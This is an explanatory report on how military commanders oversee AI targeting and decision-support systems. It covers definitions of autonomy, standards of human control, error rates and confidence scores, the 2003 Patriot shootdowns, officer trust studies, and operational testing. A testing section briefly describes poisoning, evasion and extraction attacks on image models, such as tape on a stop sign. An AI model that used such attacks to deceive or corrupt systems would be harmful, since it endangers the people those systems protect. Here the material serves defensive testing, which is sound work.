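# Military commanders' understanding and oversight of AI weapon systems

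## What commanders oversee and why AI makes it harder

A military commander is the officer with authority over a force and its use of weapons. International law makes commanders answerable for the attacks they order. They may attack only lawful targets, must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to limit that harm. Commanders have always carried out these duties with equipment that other people designed. An officer who orders a missile strike has usually never seen the missile's guidance code and could not understand it. She relies on the trials the missile passed, her crews' training, and years of reports about how that type of missile behaves.

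Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons that select and strike targets by themselves, and in software that recommends targets to people. Overseeing these systems still means learning what a system does, testing it, approving it, watching it in use, contracting with its supplier and deciding who is accountable for a wrongful strike. This work has become harder mainly because of how developers make AI systems and how often they change them.

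### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Armed forces divide the path from a first detection to a finished strike into steps, and call the whole a targeting cycle or kill chain. For targets that turn up during an operation, a common version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. (Staffs plan other strikes days or weeks ahead, through a slower process with much the same work in it.)

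Suppose the target is a mobile missile launcher. Intelligence analysts search drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals for signs of it (find), then establish its exact location and confirm that it is a launcher and not a lorry (fix). Because it moves, someone has to keep a sensor on it (track). Staff officers choose a weapon and estimate the harm to people nearby, a legal adviser gives an opinion, and the commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves or refuses the strike (target). The weapon's operator fires it (engage). Analysts then study images of the site to judge what the weapon hit and whether the force needs to strike again (assess).

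AI is used most at the start of this sequence, where there is more data than analysts can look through. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes image-recognition models that pick out vehicles, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds, other models that sift phone calls, radio traffic and social-media posts, and large language models (the kind behind chatbots) that draft briefings from the results. One product it examines, MetaConstellation, from the US software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and ship-tracking signals, runs such models on them and alerts users when the data meet conditions the users have set. Other software ranks candidate targets and proposes courses of action, so AI is also involved in the commander's own step. Models on board a weapon can also keep tracking a target during the final approach. Just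 Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis of US policy, adds that in the war in Iran AI is already automating or advising on steps before and after anyone fires.

By the time a question reaches the commander, software may have shaped most of what is on the screen. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a hypothetical case. At 02:47, a model supplied by an allied force recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. An allied intelligence team, none of whom the commander has met, spent sixteen hours building the supporting picture. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for the legal adviser. The scenario is not evidence of how long such decisions usually take, but it shows how an officer can formally approve a strike while being able to examine almost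 none of the evidence behind it.

### Who selects the target

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive governing these weapons, contains the field's most widely cited definitions. They distinguish weapons by who selects the target.

An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone arguably met that definition as early as the 1990s, because it detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters without an operator choosing the particular radar. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a small drone that waits in the air and then dives on its target), were semi-autonomous because an operator chose the target, though the munition could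 pursue it even after losing its data link.

A *decision-support system* gathers information and recommends targets or actions, but it does not fire weapons, and a person decides what to do. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza, though its role is disputed. The magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in 2024 that the army relied on AI-derived target lists on a large scale. The army calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In both accounts, the decision to strike formally belongs to a person.

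It is harder to tell who selected a target than the definitions suggest. A Just Security article says the directive does not make clear how narrow a "specific target group" has to be, but the glossary accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks and expressly rules out a general class of target or a particular model of tank. One of the article's cases is still difficult under that definition. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is hard to say whether the operator or the drones selected them.

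Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous can also depend more on orders and settings than on hardware. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can run the whole mission while a person watches and may step in. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement. By this account, crews use the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon although it is capable of autonomous operation, and anyone who can relax the rule about the final decision can make it an autonomous one.

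The Department of Defense directive applies only to weapon systems, so it would normally not cover decision-support software, such as a headquarters program that suggests targets. It does cover the same function inside a weapon, because it lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. The difference may look slight to a commander, since software suggested the target in both cases.

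### What changes when behaviour is learned

Autonomy and learning are separate properties. Harpy could hunt radars in the 1990s because radars emit signals that engineers can describe in rules. Another engineer can read those rules and work out what the weapon will do. Early decision-support systems were similar. Wood and colleagues trace them to the 1970s, when developers built them as intricate decision trees and improved them by adding expert knowledge by hand.

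Developers build a trained model differently. They collect a large set of examples, such as images in which people have marked every missile launcher, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs match the marks. Nobody writes down what a launcher looks like, which makes the method attractive because nobody could write a rule that identifies every launcher, whatever the light and even when netting half hides it.

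An AI model trained to recognise targets can learn to rely on the wrong features of its training images. If most of the images show launchers on open ground with fresh tyre tracks around them, the model may give the tracks as much weight as the vehicle. It could then miss a launcher parked on tarmac, or flag a farm lorry in a muddy field. This example is invented, but anyone who builds such models is familiar with this type of failure. Developers find the problem by testing, and only in conditions they thought to test, because reading the design would not reveal it.

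Updates to AI systems are also harder to check. An engineer who corrects a conventional program changes certain lines and can usually tell which functions depend on them, so if the correction has surprising side effects, the engineer knows where to start looking. Retraining a model can change all its internal numbers at once. The new version may do better on average but still get some images wrong that the old version got right, and the user can't identify those images from a list of changes.

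### Novelty, opacity and rate of change

Commanders face three difficulties here that are worth keeping apart, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Commanders who want to learn from others' experience with learned targeting have only a short record to draw on, and much of it is disputed. Harpy has been around for three decades, but learned targeting for only a few years. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator, but the description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously. The parties disagree about the number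 of targets Lavender produced, its error rate and even what the system is. Wood and colleagues add that many details are classified and that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

Opacity means that a model gives no readable reason for an output. In the Australian scene, the model produces the figure 0.94 along with its recommendation, but only testing in similar conditions can show whether 94 out of 100 such recommendations are right. The Department of Defense directive calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Data sources and logs can realistically meet that standard, but it is much harder to meet for the inside of a large model. Palantir advertises a function that lets MetaConstellation's users ask in plain English for clarification of an output. This may well help an analyst trace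 which sensor a detection came from, but a language model's fluent explanation does not necessarily describe how a separate image-recognition model came to mark a vehicle as a launcher. Opacity also differs from commercial secrecy, because a supplier that releases the documents it has withheld still cannot provide a reason that its own engineers are unable to read.

AI's rate of change is the one difficulty that can be partly measured. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains an index that combines many tests of language models into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's article on Epoch's July 2026 analysis, also reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the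 top was about seven weeks.

Military careers and programmes move more slowly. A US battalion or brigade commander typically holds the post for about two years, and a major weapons programme often takes a decade or more to reach the field. These figures are rules of thumb, not official averages. At the pace since February 2024, the lead on the index would change hands about 15 times during a two-year command and more than 70 times during a ten-year programme.

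The index measures commercial models, which matter here because integrators, the companies or units that build another firm's model into a working military system, now put them into targeting software, including the US military's Maven Smart System. A new top-ranked model does not by itself change the system a commander uses, and a force can keep an old version for as long as the supplier supports it. One supplier's release dates are probably a better guide than changes in the ranking to the updates an integrator must handle. According to Epoch AI's table, Anthropic released versions 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 of its Claude Opus model between 24 November 2025 and 28 May 2026, at intervals of roughly ten, ten and six weeks.

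The Pentagon also wants to deliver all its software faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, a September 2026 instruction directs Pentagon components to deliver software continuously through automated pipelines, connect operational evaluations to those pipelines, and align governance with the speed of delivery.

Units usually get to know a new weapon by using it for a few years, but frequent updates make that experience less reliable. If the model inside the weapon changes every ten weeks, some of what a unit has learned applies only to a version no longer in service, and nobody can say in advance which part.

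### Competing standards of human involvement

Governments broadly accept that people should have some part in decisions to use force, but they have not settled on how to word this. The Cove quotes the British and NATO wordings below, and *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the United Nations wording.

| Standard | Wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
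| United States, 2023 directive | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Which level is appropriate in a given operation |
| United Kingdom, military AI rules of 2024 and wider policy | "Appropriate human oversight"; "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Whether oversight means approving each strike or watching over many |
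| NATO, principles of 2021, revised 2024 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Which person is responsible, and at which step |
| Many states and campaigners | "Meaningful human control" | What makes control meaningful: time, information, or the power to stop an attack |
| United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | How much of either a given context demands |

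The American standard is deliberately vague. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, noted that the 2023 revision of the directive again did not clarify the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations, which explained that the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. This is reasonable, because one rule could hardly cover both a ship defending itself against a salvo of missiles and a planned strike on a building in a city. But commanders cannot tell from the phrase alone whether a given decision met the standard, and neither can those who investigate the decision afterwards.

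The directive also requires that a weapon complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Engineers can test these requirements, but they concern the weapon's design. A weapon designed to allow human judgment can still be used in an operation where nobody has time to exercise it. For that case, the directive imposes only a general duty on those who authorise or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

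Meaningful human control goes further and requires people to keep real control when force is used. Forty-two states endorsed it in a joint statement to the United Nations expert group in September 2025. Hepworth and colleagues note that the term still has no agreed meaning. They also object on military grounds that "control" implies close management of machines with little autonomy, and so will fit less and less as the machines do more. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", modelled on mission command, in which a commander sets the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. But mission command depends on trust and shared understanding between people, and Hepworth and colleagues rate several of its principles as only conditionally applicable to machines. A commander can usually ask a subordinate who misreads an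 order what he took it to mean but, for the reasons above, often cannot get a dependable explanation of a trained model's behaviour from the model.

The Cove's article treats the American, British and NATO formulas as closely related because they rest on the same law, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and customary international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol, so only the customary rules bind it. The formulas differ in procedure, training and record-keeping, and these differences can affect commanders through the software they use. The article claims that Australian officers who deploy with allies in practice follow whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool, because published Australian doctrine has not chosen one.

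The wording may still change. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update its directive within 90 days, but no replacement appears to have come out by early December. In October, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. In November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the expert group meets, gave the group two years to develop an international instrument on these weapons (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). They left it to the group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

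## What a commander needs to know about a system

Whether governments settle on "judgment" or "control", nobody can exercise either over a system without knowing something about it. The closest thing to an agreed rule on how much they need to know is a political declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve these systems so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). That wording leaves open how much understanding is sufficient.

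### How much understanding is enough

An engineer who understands how a large model works internally can still be unable to tell why it flagged a particular lorry. A commander who spent a month learning the same material would be hardly any better at deciding whether to trust the flag.

A commander needs to know how a system behaves. Every system has an operating envelope, the conditions in which tests have shown how well it performs. These include targets, terrain, weather, countermeasures and data. A commander who knows the envelope knows roughly how often the system is right over open ground in daylight, how much worse it performs in towns, and where nobody has tested it.

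A commander also has to know when to stop relying on a system. Knowing its test results isn't enough, because conditions may have changed since the last briefing. The fighting may have moved into a town, or the first snow may have fallen. So she needs a set of warning signs and a plan for what to do when they appear. A headquarters might stop acting on the system's recommendations if the number of flags triples with no known enemy movement, if two other sensors disagree with the model, or if the supplier has installed a version that nobody has tried locally.

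A commander probably needs to know only how a system behaves and when to stop it, and test engineers can deal with the model's internal workings. Some scholars ask for more. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) quotes the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who holds that users need adequate information about the target, the system and the context. She adds that the system must be predictable, transparent, reliable and properly tested, with trained operators and time for a person to intervene. Nearly all of these requirements concern the system's behaviour and the circumstances of its use. Transparency is the exception, and if it means readable reasons for each output, few learned systems would qualify.

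### The comparison with older weapons

Armies have not traditionally required commanders to explain how their weapons work. For centuries, gunners with little grasp of aerodynamics fired from range tables that others had compiled from trial shots. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Both groups relied on a record of results instead of an explanation. Why, then, should a commander have to understand a neural network when earlier commanders did not have to understand a gyroscope?

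A commander does not need an explanation of how a system works, but a record of its results supports a prediction only if the next use resembles the earlier ones. A shell's flight depends on a few quantities, such as charge, elevation, wind and air density, and a gunner in a new country can measure them and correct the firing table. An image-recognition model's output can depend on anything in the picture, and nobody has a short list of what matters. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, give the example of a model trained on rural scenes and then used in a city. The commander can see that the scenery has changed, but no formula converts the rural error rate into an urban one, so someone has to test the model again.

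A model's errors also cluster on particular kinds of object. If 2% of shells are duds, a battery that fires a hundred can expect about two, spread at random. But if a model mistakes one make of fuel lorry for a missile launcher, it will probably do so nearly every time that lorry appears, in every unit running the same version. A model with an average error rate of 2% can therefore be wrong nearly every time about one kind of civilian vehicle. Asking a neighbouring unit to confirm the target doesn't help if that unit uses the same software.

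A recognition model also has a different role from a gunner. The gunner has to know where the shell will land, after someone else has decided what is there. The model contributes to that decision, so its errors directly affect whether the target is lawful.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to enemy manipulation "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It argues that the conditions for overseeing a system are largely set once it is fielded. This is a fair warning against expecting a well-informed officer to make up for a bad design. She cannot repair the model, but she can keep it out of conditions it handles badly if someone has told her what they are.

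### Six facts to state before use

Before using a system, a commander should be able to state the six facts below without asking the supplier. The example answers describe a hypothetical model that searches drone video for missile launchers.

| Fact | A usable answer | An answer that should worry her |
|---|---|---|
| Intended targets | Two named types of wheeled launcher, and no other vehicles | "Military vehicles" |
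| Training data | Drone images of open farmland, mostly in summer; few towns, no snow | "Millions of images" |
| Known failure modes | Flags one make of fuel lorry; misses launchers under netting | "None so far" |
| Error rates by condition | Open ground by day: finds 95% of launchers, flags 1% of other objects. Towns: 80% and 4%. Night: untested | "99% accurate" |
| Model version | 3.2, installed on 4 May; the error rates come from trials of 3.2 | "The latest one" |
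| How to halt it | The duty officer switches off recommendations at this console, and crews can abort a weapon in flight until ten seconds before impact | "There's always a person in the loop" |

The answers on the right are typical of a salesman or a hurried staff officer. Each might be true, but they are no use to a commander, who cannot learn from them when to doubt the system.

Testers establish the error rates, and the commander's staff can keep the other answers up to date. The six answers for a system fit on a card, though a commander may still find it hard to keep track of them if her brigade runs dozens of systems. The version is the entry most likely to go out of date, and when it changes, the recorded error rates are out of date too.

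### Reading an accuracy figure

Even a correct error rate is easy to misread. Suppose a surveillance system examines 100,000 objects in a region, 500 of which are military targets. It detects 95% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. The system then flags 475 real targets (95% of 500) and 995 other objects (1% of 99,500), so only about 32% of its 1,470 flags are correct.

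The system sorts 98,980 of the 100,000 objects correctly, so the supplier could truthfully call it 99% accurate. But a program that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate.

The flags are mostly wrong because real targets are rare. The same system, with the same error rates, gives very different results where targets are more or less common:

| Real targets among 100,000 objects | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
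|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 48 | about 1,000 | about 5% |
| 500 | 475 | 995 | about 32% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | about 91% |

A unit that learned to trust the system where one object in ten was a target would be badly wrong to trust it as much in a quiet rear area. The example also shows why a commander should ask about the false alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would increase the share of flags that are correct in the middle row only to 33%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 83%.

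### What a confidence score means

Many systems attach a confidence score to each flag, like the 0.94 in the Australian scenario. In a typical image classifier, the last step converts the model's internal totals into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across the possible labels. These numbers look like probabilities, but the step does not guarantee that 94% of the objects scoring 0.94 are launchers, and large networks often produce scores that are too high. A model is called calibrated when its scores match the observed rates, and engineers can adjust the scores against a set of test images until they match.

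The match holds only for conditions like those of the test. If launchers appear in half the test images, a calibrated score of 0.94 means odds of nearly 16 to 1 that the object is a launcher. In the region above, with launchers as the 500 targets, there are 199 other objects for each launcher instead of one. If the model is used there, and launchers and other objects look just as they did in the test, the odds fall by a factor of 199, to about 1 to 13. The screen still shows 0.94, but the chance that the flag is right is about 7%.

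The score also compares only the labels the model was trained to use. If those are "launcher", "tank" and "lorry", and the object is a combine harvester, the model still has to divide the total among the three, and "launcher" may get most of it. A high score for "launcher" does not rule out that the launcher is a decoy or that a family is sheltering beside it. The commander can usefully ask her staff how many past recommendations with scores near 0.94, from this version and over this kind of ground, turned out to be right.

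### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Rare targets and crews' trained trust in a weapon system had already combined to kill people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though the system used no learned model. American and allied forces deployed about 60 units of Patriot, an air-defence missile system, to defend against ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But two of Patriot's eleven engagements shot down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile homing on the battery's radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

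Those nine missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition sorties. The task force put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even an error that occurred once in a million observations could lead to a shootdown.

The task force blamed the equipment aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The task force also blamed weak links to other air-defence systems, which could leave a battery very much on its own, and a largely automatic operating procedure, with crews whom the Army had trained to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but not the sky over Iraq, which was full of friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and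 control, which meant changing the software, displays and training.

Other inquiries examined the crews more closely. In 2004 the Army's chief of air defence artillery asked a research team to study them. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, he was concerned about a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation". The Army's own board of inquiry called for reassessing how much expertise the job requires. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the later work on crew vigilance, attributes the losses to a mix of human and machine failures. But a spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the task force's report confirmed the system had performed as designed.

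Raytheon may well be right that the system performed as designed, but that doesn't show it was suited to this battle, because the designers had planned for a different one. It also seems unfair to blame the crews for trusting the software when the Army had taught them to. Commanders could have seen the danger without understanding the code, but they needed to know that the automatic mode was designed for heavy missile attacks and that the identification equipment kept failing in exercises.

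Teaching crews to distrust machines would not solve the problem either. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis air-defence system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress.

### What officers trust

To study what makes officers trust AI, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. The services will draw future generals and admirals from this group. Each officer rated nine randomly assembled descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a war against a strong opponent. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings, and says the sample does not represent the US military.

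Lushenko found that average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most accurate technologies and 0.59 for the least accurate. Trust was 0.68 when people shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths affected trust most, and it fell to 0.47 at the highest toll. Both American and international regulation raised trust. Whether adversaries also used the technology made no clear difference.

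One officer wanted strike systems that run without a human to show "precision above 95 percent accuracy". Engineers use "precision" to mean the share of a system's flags that are correct. The surveillance system in the example above has a 95% detection rate but 32% precision. Two people could agree on a 95% requirement and have very different systems in mind if one meant detection rate and the other meant precision.

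Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports a separate experiment that month in which officers at the same two colleges supported battlefield AI under machine supervision more than they trusted it. This matters for oversight because an officer who doubts a system may still go along with using it. Officers with more education also trusted AI less, though this is an improvement only if the systems deserve less trust.

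In a newer survey, *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen questioned 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. Many said they would rely directly on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield only if the system had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice and had an operating logic they could understand. A force can meet the first two conditions by running trials, but not the third. By autumn 2025, opinion had also moved against confining AI to routine data collection. Most answers favoured using it as widely as possible, and some officers argued that limits would only give an adversary the advantage.

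All these surveys record what officers say about hypothetical systems. Lushenko's descriptions included the number of civilians who would die, which no commander knows in advance. The surveys cannot show whether an officer would recognise a bad recommendation.

### Officer education and its measured effect

Military schools have added AI to their teaching. At West Point, the US Army's academy, all cadets learn to work with AI tools. A US Army guide to data literacy warns commanders and staffs about seven kinds of bias, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the Army's staff college, want training with AI to teach officers not to over-rely on it, because they fear that officers who habitually defer to it will lose the practical judgment that command requires. Students on Britain's staff course have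 explored large language models in their research, according to the Defence Academy's *Advanced Command and Staff Course symposium explores key defence concepts*. Combes (2025), at the Baltic Defence College, has offered other military schools frameworks for bringing AI into their teaching while keeping people in command.

Most of this training seems to cover AI in general or the use of chatbots for staff work. An officer could probably complete such a course without seeing the error rates of the targeting system she will later command.

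The best available evidence on whether education works comes from Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025 they had 236 West Point cadets identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture showed enough to reveal the error, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8% of cases, and the comparison group did so in an estimated 18%.

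Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely reason but say they cannot prove it. Another possible reason is that the two samples were taken three years apart, with public exposure to AI in between. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against the public's 52%, though the difference remains after adjusting for practice scores. If lessons about AI were protecting the cadets, one would expect knowledge of and experience with AI to predict who followed bad advice, but they did not.

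When the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often as when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. Responding to evidence of testing is sensible, but here the label carried no information because the experimenters decided at random whether the advice was correct. A supplier's unsupported claim of extensive testing might sway a well-taught officer just as much.

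The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, in about 44% and 45% of trials. These figures may overstate their reluctance, because the number of trials is close to what one would expect if the count included people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

A US Army War College wargame in July 2025 suggests that warnings alone do little. At the outset, the organisers discouraged one team from using a generative AI system, but the players turned to it as soon as the rules allowed. The system's plan ignored resource limits. The team noticed the flaw half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) call this evidence anecdotal and recommend that planners break models in training before using them in operations.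 Schools could test this advice by planting errors in an exercise and comparing how many officers catch them with and without the training.

### Explanation tools

Some suppliers offer tools that show users how a model reached an output. For an image model this is often a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the result. If a model trained to detect launchers had learned to rely on tyre tracks, a heat map might reveal the problem, and the engineers could then collect better training images.

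Giordano and Annett (2026) argue in *Controlling Command* that only systems that give clear, explainable reasoning should be authorised for combat. Officers tend to want this too. Turunen and Keinonen conclude from the Finnish, American and Australian surveys that officers trust a system more as they understand how it works. But more trust helps only when the recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review of research, report that the designs that best reduce overreliance push users to question an output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. For a commander with ninety seconds to decide, the original image and the system's error rate for that kind of terrain are probably more useful than a heat map.

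## Testing a system before it is fielded

The error rates a commander needs come from tests, which armed forces run in two stages. In developmental testing, the programme office and the supplier check whether the system meets its specification and fix what doesn't work. In operational testing, a separate military test organisation has ordinary crews use the system in conditions close to those of war. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

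### Defining the task

Before testers can evaluate a model that searches drone video for missile launchers, they have to write down the operating envelope they will try to confirm, including which launchers the model should find and from what height. They also have to define what counts as a failure. Missing a launcher endangers different people than wrongly flagging a fuel lorry does, and how many of each error a force can accept is a question for commanders and lawyers more than for engineers.

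Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another type. Good test results often don't carry over either. Tests showing that a model reliably finds launchers in drone video don't show that it can do so in satellite images, even if the supplier sells both capabilities under one product name.

Defining a system's task precisely makes the system testable, but the task may still be the wrong one. For example, testing Patriot only against heavy missile attacks would not have revealed the danger to friendly aircraft over Iraq. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says technical measures may not reflect how well a system performs in operations. A system that finds 95% of launchers instead of 90% is little help if its alerts reach headquarters after the launchers have driven away.

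### Building the test data

The manual distinguishes four datasets. Developers build the model with training data and tune it with validation data. They share the test data with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the independent test data to themselves, and it must not contain any examples from the other three datasets.

Withholding test data from a supplier guards against inflated scores, which can arise even when no one cheats. A supplier that tries twenty versions of a model on the same images and delivers the best scorer has partly picked the version that happened to suit those images, and that version will usually do a little worse on new ones.

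The independent data must represent real operations and include faulty inputs and conditions missing from the training data. The manual allows synthetic images, which is realistic because few forces have thousands of pictures of, for example, an enemy's newest launcher under camouflage netting in winter. Even with real pictures, the analysts labeling them sometimes can't tell what is under the netting.

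Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, at first had representative training data for its image-recognition software only from the Middle East and Afghanistan, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The software proved of little use for monitoring refugee movements in Ukraine after Russia's invasion, and the programme had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Tests using only the original imagery would not have revealed this weakness.

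### Running simulations

Simulation lets testers try conditions that are too rare, dangerous or expensive to stage. If light, weather, terrain, height, speed and camouflage each have four settings, a computer can run all 4,096 combinations, which are too many for any army to fly. The manual mentions combinatorial testing, which works through such interactions systematically, and fuzz testing, which feeds software random and unexpected inputs to see what breaks it.

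A simulator contains only what its builders put in. If they draw snow as a white surface and leave out glare and wet lenses, a model can do well in simulated snow and badly in real snow. The manual therefore tells testers to check how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its surroundings, a check that takes at least a few flights in real snow.

### Field trials with real crews

In a field trial, soldiers similar to the eventual users operate the finished system on its real hardware. Engineers often shrink a model to fit the small computer on a drone, and under the manual, testers should consider how this affects the model's behaviour. Testers also have to judge whether users can predict what the system will do, notice unexpected behaviour, and react in time to prevent harm, which they cannot learn from a dataset.

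The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, presents the series as a successful collaboration between soldiers and technology companies. In the first exercise, in late 2020, teams used commercial satellite imagery and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank standing in the open on a US base, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. This was a modest, sensible start, but in a war an inflatable tank is a decoy, and identifying it as a tank, which counted as a success in the exercise, would be a mistake.

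Militaries run few realistic trials because each one ties up crews, aircraft and training grounds. Crews who know that testers are watching probably check the system's recommendations more carefully than tired crews do months into a war.

### Attacking the system

Testers also try to defeat the system as an enemy would. They can jam its data link and satellite navigation, put out decoys and disguise vehicles. The manual also requires attacks on the AI itself. Testers must try poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, which gives the finished model inputs designed to deceive it. They must also try interrogation and extraction, which means querying the model and drawing information out of it.

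ARI describes an experiment in which pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system classify it with high confidence as a speed limit sign. Developers would not have found this weakness by collecting more photographs of ordinary stop signs.

When testers attack a system successfully, the developers have something to fix, but a failed attack shows only that those testers found no way in with the time and access they had. Poisoning is probably the hardest attack to detect, because a poisoned model can work normally on everything except the kind of object the enemy chose.

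### Reporting the limits to the user

The manual requires a model card, which is a short document describing a model's capabilities, limits and measured performance, and a data card, which explains where the data came from. Engineers mostly write such documents for other engineers, so someone still has to turn them into answers a commander can use in an operation.

Averages are the main thing to watch for, because they can hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose testers show the model 900 launchers in summer scenes and 100 in winter scenes. If it finds 99% of the summer launchers and 60% of the winter ones, the report can truthfully give a detection rate of 95%. A commander about to fight in winter needs the 60% figure. If nobody tested the model in winter scenes, the report should say so.

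### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *p* need that chance to be 5% or less, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

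If a system completes 299 trials without a failure, that is good evidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would get through that many trials without a failure less than one time in twenty.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 days |
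| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 8 years |

To estimate how many trials they need, testers can divide three by the failure rate they want to rule out. This estimate applies only if every trial succeeds. If testers plan to allow one failure, they need 473 trials instead of 299 to rule out a rate of 1 in 100.

Field trials can't keep up with the pace of model releases. Recent versions of Claude Opus have typically come out ten weeks apart, which allows 700 trials at ten a day before the next version is released. If all 700 succeed, they rule out failure rates above about 1 in 230.

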